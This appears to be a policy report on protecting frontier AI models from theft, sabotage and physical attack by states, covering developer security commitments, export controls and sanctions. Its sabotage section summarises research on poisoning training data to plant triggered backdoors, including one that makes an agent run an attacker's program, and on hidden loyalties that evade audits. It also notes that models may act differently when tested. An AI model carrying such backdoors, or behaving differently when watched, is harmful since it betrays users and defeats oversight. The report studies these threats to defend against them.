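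In April 2026, on the day Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group, unauthorised users reportedly got in through access the company had given a contractor. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, they reached the model and could presumably use it. Nothing in that account suggests that they copied its weights, so Anthropic could cut them off.

In the weeks before, Anthropic had accidentally revealed information about the same model through a badly configured website system and exposed the source code of Claude Code. These embarrassing mistakes cast doubt on how well the company managed its contractors and published files, but they aren't evidence of how well it guarded the weights, which may have had much stronger protection.

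These cases don't show whether a top intelligence service has already gained access to a developer's network. Ding worked under his own name, and leaked models are public by definition, but a spy agency that stole weights would use them quietly. The lack of a known theft by such an agency is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

### How far have developers got?

There seems to be no public, independent test of any developer against RAND's scale. The two outside estimates are both personal judgements. Thiergart said in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4 and some were well behind. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the industry at roughly SL3, but did not explain how it reached that estimate.

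The two estimates are consistent, since a year of work could plausibly take companies from the edge of SL3 to SL3. Some individual measures are more advanced. Anthropic reports that it allows only approved programs to run on certain machines, which is an SL4 measure. But RAND's scale applies to the whole system, and an attacker can avoid its strongest defenses.

If the estimates are right, the average frontier developer can probably keep out criminals but not a leading cyber power's standard operations. Such a state could then probably steal a frontier model, and would be more likely to succeed if it made the theft a priority. These conclusions are uncertain because outsiders know little about the defences and even less about which attacks states have tried.

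### What developers promise

Developers publish policies that set out how much security they will provide as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards to match. Its "ASL-3" security had to protect weights against thieves who do not work for states. A model that could dramatically speed up AI research would require at least "ASL-4" security, which had to resist theft by states.

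Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations include protection "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace rare experts in designing new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that automate AI research.

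Anthropic plans to keep at least its ASL-3 protections, log everything important in its AI development, and fund "moonshot" security research. It does not promise any particular level of protection against states, but it does promise to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its close competitors can already make such a case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

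Other developers made weaker or vaguer promises in 2025. Google DeepMind planned SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo criticised this because SL2 is too weak to stop crime syndicates or insiders. Google DeepMind also presented its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry, a year before Anthropic made its change. Meta's policy promised to restrict access to its most dangerous models and protect them from theft, as far as was technically feasible and commercially practical. xAI aimed to stop motivated thieves who did not work for a state.

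OpenAI's Preparedness Framework usefully requires extra safeguards during development once a model reaches or is expected to reach the "Critical" level of danger, even if OpenAI never releases it. Many other frameworks lack this rule. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* criticizes the policy for giving few details of these safeguards. Nevo made a similar objection earlier, in 2025, about the level below Critical, where he found no commitment to any concrete security measure.

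### Realism or retreat?

Anthropic defends its new policy as realistic. It argues that if one company stopped to build better defences while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful company would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. The argument also applies to theft, because a state that wants a frontier model can choose among several developers. If their models are about equally good, it will steal from the least protected one, so one company's expensive security does little to keep the technology from that state.

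The old promise may also have been impossible to keep. If defences against states were still years away, as Nevo and the SL5 Task Force believed, Anthropic might have had to stop training for years or break the promise. A public plan it can meet, with regular progress reports, could be more useful than a rule it would abandon under pressure.

Critics can answer that Anthropic removed the promise just as it was about to matter. It had already weakened the policy in May 2025, about a week before it first applied ASL-3 to a model, when it excluded sophisticated insiders and all insiders recruited by states from the threats that ASL-3 had to stop. Anthropic explained that the weapons risk it was worried about came more from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. Ding's case shows that a single employee can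 take valuable secrets, although those secrets were not weights.

The promises to delay are also easy to escape. One applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic decides for itself whether it does, and with several rivals close behind, it may never have such a lead. The other promise doesn't apply if even one close competitor has poor safeguards.

The realist argument justifies dropping a promise to pause much better than it justifies dropping a promise about security. A company that stops training loses ground to its rivals every day. A company that builds a hardware data cap or removes spare copies of its weights spends money and loses some convenience, but it can keep training. And if it has the best model in some field, as Anthropic seemed to have in cyber operations when it restricted Mythos Preview, a thief can't get a real substitute by stealing from a less secure rival. Anthropic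 could have dropped its promise to pause and still committed to reaching SL4 by a fixed date, whatever its competitors did.

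## How can a state sabotage an AI system, and what protects against it?

A developer can keep its weights secret and still train its next model on data that a hostile state has corrupted. Security specialists call secrecy "confidentiality" and freedom from tampering "integrity". *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that governments and developers have neglected integrity. RAND's security levels cover theft, and the risk of losing revenue gives companies a reason to prevent outages, but no scale like RAND's exists for protection against tampering.

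If a saboteur simply made a model less capable, the developer would probably notice during routine performance tests. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about hidden behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances. In their fictional example, Chinese intelligence corrupts a coding assistant so that it writes exploitable bugs, but only in American software, and the developer takes nine months to find out.

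### Poisoned training data

Because developers collect so much training data from the web, anyone who publishes there can try to plant harmful material in the data, which is called data poisoning. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase or situation (the trigger) switches on. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests miss the backdoor.

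Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be a huge amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught it to respond to a trigger phrase with gibberish.

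The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent, the attacker would have had to supply about 600 times as much text.

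The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is harmless and about the simplest behaviour a model can learn. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with "low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor.

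### Do harmful backdoors survive?

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reported a more dangerous behaviour, in which a backdoor made an AI agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer.

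The backdoor survived. When the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's request, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of the test requests. It never did so on a standard set of ordinary requests, and it scored about as well on ability tests as a model without the backdoor.

That figure is higher than many readers would expect because it counts a success in any of 32 tries. If every try had the same odds, a success rate of about 8 per cent per try would produce it. Hu and colleagues count this way because an attacker gets many chances and needs only one success, which is a reasonable assumption for an agent with thousands of users.

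The attack also took far more than 250 documents. The main experiments poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text, roughly half a million documents. With a rarer trigger, cutting the number of poisoned documents to 2,500 reduced the success rate from 20 per cent to 1.4 per cent, in single training runs. Using 50,000 documents gave only 0.8 per cent, so the exact figures at this level are unreliable.

Researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether data poisoning affects larger models more. Larger models were more vulnerable in Hu and colleagues' experiments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over its rival, then trained the models on clean data. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one 11 times larger kept under 15 per cent. In *Sequential Data Poisoning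 in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training switched off a backdoor planted at an earlier stage. These experiments used different behaviours and training methods, and all the models were small by frontier standards, so it is unclear which result would hold for a frontier model.

### Does poison reach real training data?

Developers filter web text heavily before training on it, so most poisoned text never reaches a model. Graf and colleagues simulated this process for comments planted on other people's web pages. About 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled had comment sections. Of the planted comments, 71.9 per cent survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters. Together, these figures give each attempt about a 0.13 per cent chance of reaching the training data. Getting 250 documents in would therefore take roughly 190,000 attempts, which is a lot for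 a prankster but manageable for a state with automated accounts.

Junk planted on the real web has also ended up in training data. Some website owners use a program called Nepenthes to trap AI companies' web crawlers in an endless maze of junk pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, saved 53 pages of one such maze in 2025. One of them ended up in FineWeb, a published training set. This was protest, not state sabotage, and one page is far too few to plant anything in a model.

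Banerjee and Aarne also cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put text in public code repositories. The text reportedly let users of DeepSeek's R1 model bypass its safeguards. Their source is an article he co-wrote, so the claim needs independent confirmation. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state planting a backdoor in a frontier model.

### The Pravda network

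The best-known suspected attempt by a state to influence chatbots through the web is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to target chatbots more than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who call this tactic "LLM grooming" described the motive only as a "potential intent".

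A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, found that only 5 per cent of answers supported a false claim. The study put 13 questions to four popular chatbots, repeated them to allow for randomness, and collected 416 answers in Britain and Switzerland. Pravda sites appeared in 8 per cent of the answers, most of which warned the reader or described the claim as disputed.

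According to the Harvard study, NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and included in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. The study attributes the references to Pravda sites to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. Nearly all those references came in answers to very specific questions that matched stories on the sites.

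That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, because a propagandist can create a data void by inventing a story that no reputable outlet has covered. The study is also small, covers only English, and was done on a single day in April 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's chatbots.

Neither percentage measures poisoned training data. The chatbots in the Harvard study were connected to search engines, so one that cited a Pravda page may have found it in a live search. Better source rankings and warnings could fix that without retraining.

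### Provenance records, filters and tests

A provenance record lists where each piece of training data came from, when the developer collected it and what happened to it afterwards. It can include a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. These fingerprints let the developer show that nobody tampered with its stored data.

But if a page was already poisoned when the developer collected it, its provenance record will still be accurate. These records are more useful after someone finds a problem, because the developer can use them to trace other material from the same source and work out which models trained on it. They also help the developer favor trusted sources, though doing so loses much of the web's variety.

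If an attacker plants many poisoned documents, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. For example, if 250 documents are enough for a simple backdoor and the attacker has planted 100,000, the filter must catch more than 99.75 per cent. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that filters that judge the surface quality of text let published poisoning attacks through almost as often as comparable clean text.

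After training, a developer can test the model for hidden behaviour by questioning it or examining its weights. Questioning alone can fail badly. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty to a politician in several models, and outside testers who didn't know whom it favoured could hardly tell these models from clean ones. Knowing who the politician was helped only a little, since no questioning technique then exposed the loyalty in more than 17 per cent of attempts. But a check of the training data flagged planted examples. The developer, which has the data, is therefore better placed to find such a loyalty than an outside evaluator who can only send the model questions.

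Since none of these checks is certain to work, Hu and colleagues recommend screening an agent's actions before it takes them. The developer can run the agent in a sealed environment, give it as few permissions as possible and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures would stop many harmful commands, regardless of how the backdoor got there. They would be less effective against subtly biased advice or a small bug in otherwise useful code. Users who approve hundreds of requests a day will also soon stop reading them.

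### Tampered software and hardware

AI developers also depend on software and equipment from thousands of outside suppliers. The best-known warning about attacks through suppliers is the hack of SolarWinds, which sells ordinary software. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers, whom the US government linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had hidden malware in the company's updates. About 18,000 customers installed an infected update. The hackers were spying, but they could have used the same access for sabotage.

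Signed builds are meant to prevent some sabotage. The supplier builds a program from its source code and signs it with a secret key. The customer's computer checks the signature and refuses the program if someone has altered it since. The SolarWinds hackers got around this by inserting their code before the company signed the update, so the malware had a genuine signature. One remedy is for two separate teams to build the program from the same source code and compare the results, but this fails if the source code itself is malicious.

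Developers can sign model weights in the same way. The signature would show that the copy in use is the one that came out of training, but not whether someone had tampered with the training data.

Hardware is harder to inspect. In September 2024, pagers that Hezbollah had bought as ordinary equipment blew up across Lebanon because Israel had rigged them with explosives. A state could tamper with a shipment of AI chips less noticeably, for example so that they leak data or make occasional mistakes. No such case appears to be public. Buyers can open and examine a random sample of chips, use several suppliers and guard deliveries, but only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so a second supplier may not exist.

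### Disrupting a training run

Sabotage during training could be mistaken for ordinary technical failures. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, unexpected failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. A saboteur who caused one more failure each day might go unnoticed for a while.

Developers protect against crashes by regularly saving a copy of the unfinished model. If they save every hour, they lose about half an hour of work per crash on average, plus the time to restart. Subtle errors are worse because they also spoil the saved copies. The developer then has to work out when the errors began and go back to a copy saved before that. Repeating some calculations on different chips can help catch such errors, but it uses expensive computing time.

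The obvious precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Nobody has publicly documented a state doing this to an AI training run. Banerjee warns that the most successful operations may be the ones nobody hears about, which is possible, but no lack of evidence could refute it. In their report, he and Aarne consider state sabotage of AI models unlikely for now because AI is not yet essential to developing weapons, but they expect this to change. Some strategists want states to threaten such sabotage openly as a deterrent.

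### The strikes of 1 March 2026

Physical attacks on data centres have already happened. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon at first mentioned only "objects" that caused sparks and fire, 404 Media reported that day. On 2 March, Amazon blamed drone strikes, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*.

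Fortune (2026) reported that the strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and that water from firefighting caused further damage. Around 60 AWS services went down. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that the strikes disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software. These were general cloud facilities, not centres built for training frontier models.

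AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres, so that customers who spread their work over several zones can survive the loss of one. That wasn't enough in Bahrain, where a second zone failed in April and the whole region went offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere.

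### Did Iran aim at the data centres?

Iran's Revolutionary Guards told state media that they had attacked the facilities to determine the sites' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. They also published a list of "legitimate targets" that included offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia, according to the Croatian technology magazine Bug's *Popravak podatkovnih centara u UAE-u i Bahreinu trajat će mjesecima*.

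Two direct hits on buildings of the same company also suggest that Iran chose them deliberately. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* treats this as fact. But Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war, so some were likely to hit things by accident, and the Guards had reason to claim an accidental hit as deliberate. The near miss in Bahrain is even more ambiguous. Deliberate targeting seems likely, at least in the UAE, but confirming it independently would require evidence such as recovered flight data or intercepted orders.

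Iran's claim about military use is also hard to check. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS, according to DeepLearning.AI, but that does not show that any of the damaged buildings hosted military work. The military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations.

### Moving, copying and hardening

AWS began telling customers to move out of Bahrain after the first strike in March. This saved most of them, but only because they had several weeks before the second zone failed. To survive a war, a customer needs a current copy of its data in another country before it starts. Laws that require data to stay in the country can forbid this. The UAE usually enforces such laws strictly, but it let some organisations move data abroad while Amazon worked on repairs.

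Every backup of the weights gives AI developers another copy to guard. Keeping one encrypted copy at a distant, well-guarded site is probably a sensible compromise. Replacing the computing power is much harder. AI data centres cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt, and they are easier targets than the facilities Iran hit because they are larger.

The UAE is reconsidering its plans for a huge AI data-centre project. Options include dispersed sites, underground halls and blast-resistant buildings, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Officials have also raised the possibility of placing anti-drone systems near data centres.

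Spreading chips across many sites makes it harder to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Underground halls cost more and still need power lines and cooling equipment on the surface, where an enemy could hit them. Air defences let some weapons through. If they had stopped 95 per cent of the 2,800 fired at the UAE, 140 would still have landed. The cheapest protection may be to build the most valuable centres farther from likely enemies. By September, OpenAI still had not signed a lease for the Emirati project it had agreed to join.

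### When is a data centre a lawful target?

Under the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage at the time. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but the rule is generally accepted as customary law, which binds every state.

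A data centre that serves both a bank and an army can meet this test, because the law has no protected category for mixed use. The attacker must still take feasible precautions and call off the strike if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Iran would therefore need evidence about each building it hit. If one was processing intelligence for American air strikes, Iran would have a serious argument. A military contract that Amazon carries out elsewhere would not be enough. The Revolutionary Guards' list covers whole companies, including their offices, which goes well beyond what the rule allows. A data centre in Tehran was also reportedly hit during the war, and whoever hit it would have to pass the same test.

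The US government reads the rule more broadly than most governments do and includes some objects that help an enemy sustain its war effort, such as oil exports that pay for it. An enemy could use the same reasoning to justify attacking American data centres that bring in revenue or keep the economy running.

The law is least settled on lost data. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential guide to the law of cyber operations, reports that most of its experts did not consider data an "object" in the legal sense. On that view, an attacker weighing the damage to civilian property might count the servers but not the records on them. The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued that essential civilian data should be protected. The question matters in cases like Bahrain's, where records were lost.

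The defending side also has a duty to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible. This is difficult when armed forces rent space in commercial data centres, since other customers, such as banks, may not know whose work is running on the same site. Governments could put military computing in separate buildings and say publicly that they have done so. They would lose some of the savings of commercial cloud services and might reveal targets to an enemy, but an attacker would find it much harder to justify striking the commercial data centres.

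## Which tools do governments use, and which do experts favour?

Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts in AI, cybersecurity and national security what would do most to protect AI systems. The experts gave their highest score to a national strategy for deterring other states from theft and sabotage, ahead of every technical defence. The United States had no such strategy at the time, and it doesn't appear to have adopted one since. It responds to each incident with tools such as export controls, indictments and sanctions, which it mostly built for other purposes.

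### How the experts voted

Interviews with five experts produced a first list of 60 projects. Seven people from industry, four from government and three from civil society then met at a workshop, where they added their own ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take.

Gekker and colleagues turned each 5 into 100 points, each 4 into 10, each 3 into 1, each 2 into 0 and each 1 into −10. The average of these points is a project's importance score. They then calculated its cost-effectiveness:

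cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

A project therefore scores badly if it is difficult or many groups are already working on it, even if more work would still be useful.

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National deterrence strategy | Public hub for security resources |
| 2 | Sharing information and incident reports | Specifications for top-tier red teams |
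| 3 | Permission rules for AI agents | Incident response playbooks |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for AI agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Study of how an AI might attack its own host |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing information and incident reports |
| 7 | Audits of AI companies and systems | Security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof module for weights | Analysis of effects on society |
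| 9 | Mathematical proof of security properties | Shared terminology |
| 10 | Risk management for AI agents | Government background checks |

The large projects appear only on the importance list. They include the deterrence strategy, public-private partnerships and confidential computing, which protects weights while a chip is using them. Only the cost-effectiveness list includes the resource hub, the response playbooks and the specifications for red teams, which are friendly hackers who test a company's defences. The hub has the lowest importance score of any project in the table, 8.75, but it would be easy to build. The published scores imply that the combined penalty for effort and crowding is nearly 70 times larger for the deterrence strategy than for the hub.

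Information sharing and risk management for AI agents are on both lists. Audits scored second on cost-effectiveness, so they would have been on both too, but the published table leaves them out.

The paper's section on deterrence is labelled "Importance #10". This is probably a misprint, because the full scores in an appendix rank deterrence first with 46.89 points, just ahead of sharing threat intelligence with developers (46.75).

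The strategy's first place depends on very few people. Experts could skip a project, and its average of 46.89 is possible only if nine of the fourteen scored this one and four of them gave it a 5. If one of those four had given it a 4, the strategy would have ranked seventh. The vote is reasonable evidence that the strategy belongs near the top, but not that it beats intelligence sharing.

Gekker and colleagues found participants mostly through their professional networks. Some of the paper's co-authors also have a commercial interest in the results. Irregular sells red-teaming and audits, and its staff helped to design the workshop. Another co-author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for supervising AI agents. Neither company obviously profits from a deterrence strategy, so these interests are more of a reason to doubt the entries about red teams, audits and agents than those about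 deterrence.

Rosen and Covino's ten recommendations to the White House also include securing model weights and sharing intelligence, but not threatening to punish states that steal weights.

### Sharing intelligence with developers

An intelligence agency may learn from intercepted messages which company a foreign service plans to attack and which servers it will use. The agency can remove anything that would reveal its source and give the company the server addresses. The company then searches its records for those addresses and reports what it finds, which may lead the agency to other victims.

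For this sharing to work, the company needs staff cleared to see the secret parts and lawyers who will let them reply. Gekker and colleagues name antitrust rules and legal liability as obstacles to sharing. They propose a dedicated centre like those in banking and energy, with anonymised reports and legal protection for companies that report in good faith. The centre would need excellent security, since a spy who got in could read about every member's weaknesses.

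Rosen and Covino would give the central role to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. The office would combine secret intelligence with companies' reports and send warnings back through classified channels.

In an April 2026 memo, the White House promised to share information about distillation campaigns, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The most visible result so far is September's public advisory, which described a trade in resold access that Anthropic had already reported in February. Companies may have learned more in private briefings, which outsiders can't assess.

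### Vetting staff and testing models

An ordinary employer checks a candidate's criminal record and past jobs. For a security clearance, the US government also looks at the person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and social media, and sometimes adds a polygraph test. A false answer can be a crime. Gekker and colleagues want developers to have access to some of these checks, such as one for links to foreign intelligence services that doesn't require a full clearance.

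North Korean workers have used stolen identities and AI-generated photos to get remote jobs at American companies. Some had their work laptops sent to "laptop farms", addresses in the United States where the machines were kept while the workers operated them remotely. A thorough identity check might stop them, but predicting whether a genuine employee will turn disloyal is much harder. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both held top-secret clearances when they took classified documents, so vetting works best alongside limits on what each person can copy.

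Testing a model before release shows how much damage a thief could do with it, and therefore how well the developer should guard it, though testing does not itself prevent theft. Rosen and Covino point out that the government's testing agreements seem to cover only models that companies plan to release. The most capable models may stay inside the company for months or never be released, and a foreign intelligence service would probably want those most. Testing is also difficult because models can increasingly detect it and may behave differently when they do.

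### Laws that require security

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how a developer can meet the security duty in the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code must say which attackers their defences are meant to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. A developer could leave out foreign intelligence services by arguing that it doesn't expect them, although the AI Office could challenge this. Signatories also promise to report a serious security breach, including theft of model weights, within five days.

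California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow their procedures for securing the weights of unreleased models. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But each company chooses its own level of protection. Developers must report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so they would not have to report a spy agency quietly copying a model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with broadly similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

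These laws are too new to have much of a record. They make it harder for a company to promise good security and then neglect it, but none of them sets a minimum security level such as RAND's SL4, which is meant to withstand states' everyday espionage.

### Chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, American suppliers now need permission to sell to a data centre that rents Chinese customers more computing power than roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips provide. Suppliers also need a licence to export chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of smuggling. Some operators that already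 serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

The new rule could slow some Chinese developers considerably. Lin reports that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot, the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than developers that also train on Chinese hardware do. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to use its chips instead.

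The US government has also been inconsistent. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of 879,868 fairly advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a congressional report described in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. The approvals included 75,000 chips for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent, both of which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. Not all of these sales went through, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the chips to China.

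Export controls on chips can make stealing a model's weights less rewarding, because a thief still needs chips to run the model, and a great many to serve millions of users. A spy agency that wanted the model only for its own hackers would need far fewer, so the controls do little against that use.

The restrictions are a poor way to deter theft, however. A restriction works as a threat only if it depends on how the other side behaves. If the restrictions stay in place whatever China does, China gains nothing by leaving American developers alone.

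### The record of indictments and sanctions

In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, but none of them has stood trial. In September 2015, as the United States threatened sanctions, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye found in 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply.

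This is the best evidence that such threats can work, but the decline began in mid-2014, after the indictment and more than a year before the agreement. China was also reorganising its army and prosecuting corrupt officers at the time, which may have interrupted hacking that officers did on the side. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

An indictment restricts where the accused can travel. Police in Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal jet-engine secrets, when he went there to meet a source in 2018. An American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison, but he went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

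Sanctions have done little to stop foreign intelligence services, whose job is to gather secrets and whose officers rarely need American bank accounts. The United States imposed sanctions on Russia in April 2021, partly over the SolarWinds hack. Hackers from the intelligence service that Washington blamed for the hack broke into Microsoft's corporate email in late 2023, and Anthropic found a group apparently linked to those hackers spying on European governments in 2026.

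Companies are more vulnerable. A company on the Commerce Department's Entity List needs a licence to receive American goods or technology, and the department often refuses. Treasury sanctions can go further by freezing a company's American assets and forbidding Americans to deal with it. Many foreign banks then avoid the company too.

In 2018 the department listed Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed chipmaker accused of using secrets stolen from the American company Micron. American suppliers withdrew their engineers, and Jinhua's plans for mass production stalled. In February 2024 an American judge acquitted Jinhua because prosecutors had not proved their case. The listing had thus hurt a company that may have been innocent, years before its trial.

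Software developers are harder to hurt in this way. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025. It still copied Claude's outputs in 2026 and released GLM-5.3. Zhipu might have done better without the listing, but the penalty didn't persuade it to stop.

### What followed Bessent's threat

In June 2026 a panel of American agencies approved adding DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

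Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said on television on 21 July that the government could impose sanctions on companies that copy American models, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The next day he wrote on X that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for covert, large-scale copying that amounts to theft, according to *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft* (Güldoğan, 2026). CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* quoted the July post in September alongside the three agencies' advisory, which made the threat look newer than it was.

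Bessent's own remarks on the day of the advisory were milder. He told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese copy American models and "can never get ahead of us", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). This made the copying sound like a minor problem that hardly justified a trade dispute.

No sanctions for copying appear to have followed by early December. The Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List in late November, its first additions since October 2025, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*. They included Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China, and Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. The department listed the companies because of the risk of chip diversion, so the listings did not carry out Bessent's threat. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted any chips, and the department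 described no specific violation by Apex, according to Chinese state media outlet Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

The government was slow to take even this step. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, 17 months before the government acted. Bessent said the Treasury, the Pentagon and the State Department had supported a listing for months, as UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips* reported. President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed it to avoid a dispute with China.

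A reasonable defence of the delays is that a negotiator may get more from a threat he hasn't yet carried out. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model ‘Theft’* noted in July that Bessent was also due to represent the United States in September's AI talks with China. But China does not appear to have publicly promised to stop the copying.

Lawfare predicted that the White House's April plan would not deter Chinese developers. Anthropic's figures support that prediction, since Alibaba's huge copying campaign ran from May to July. Most of the campaign came before Bessent's post, so it is better evidence about the April plan than about the threat of sanctions.

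Some lawyers and legislators want firmer action. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, recommends penalties that escalate in phases, including the Entity List, a new executive order on sanctions, and lists that limit American investment in a company or label it as linked to the Chinese military. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a bill that would require a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. But such labels can fail in court. In October a federal judge blocked some of the Pentagon's restrictions on Alibaba.

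### The proposed deterrence strategy

Gekker and colleagues want the US government to decide before a crisis how it would respond to an attack on American AI systems. They think other states may assume that theft or sabotage carries little risk, because the government has never said what it would do if someone attacked a private AI company.

The strategy would consist of two documents. A detailed, largely classified policy would guide the agencies that have to agree on a response. A short, deliberately vaguer public declaration would warn other states. It might say, for example, that the United States will treat a theft of critical AI systems as a threat to national security and will choose how and when to respond.

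The classified policy would set out graduated responses, with heavier penalties for worse attacks. Officials would have to rank the severity of stealing weights, sabotaging a data centre, tampering with suppliers and blackmailing an employee. They would also need to decide what companies must do, such as how quickly to report a break-in, and what help companies can expect in return.

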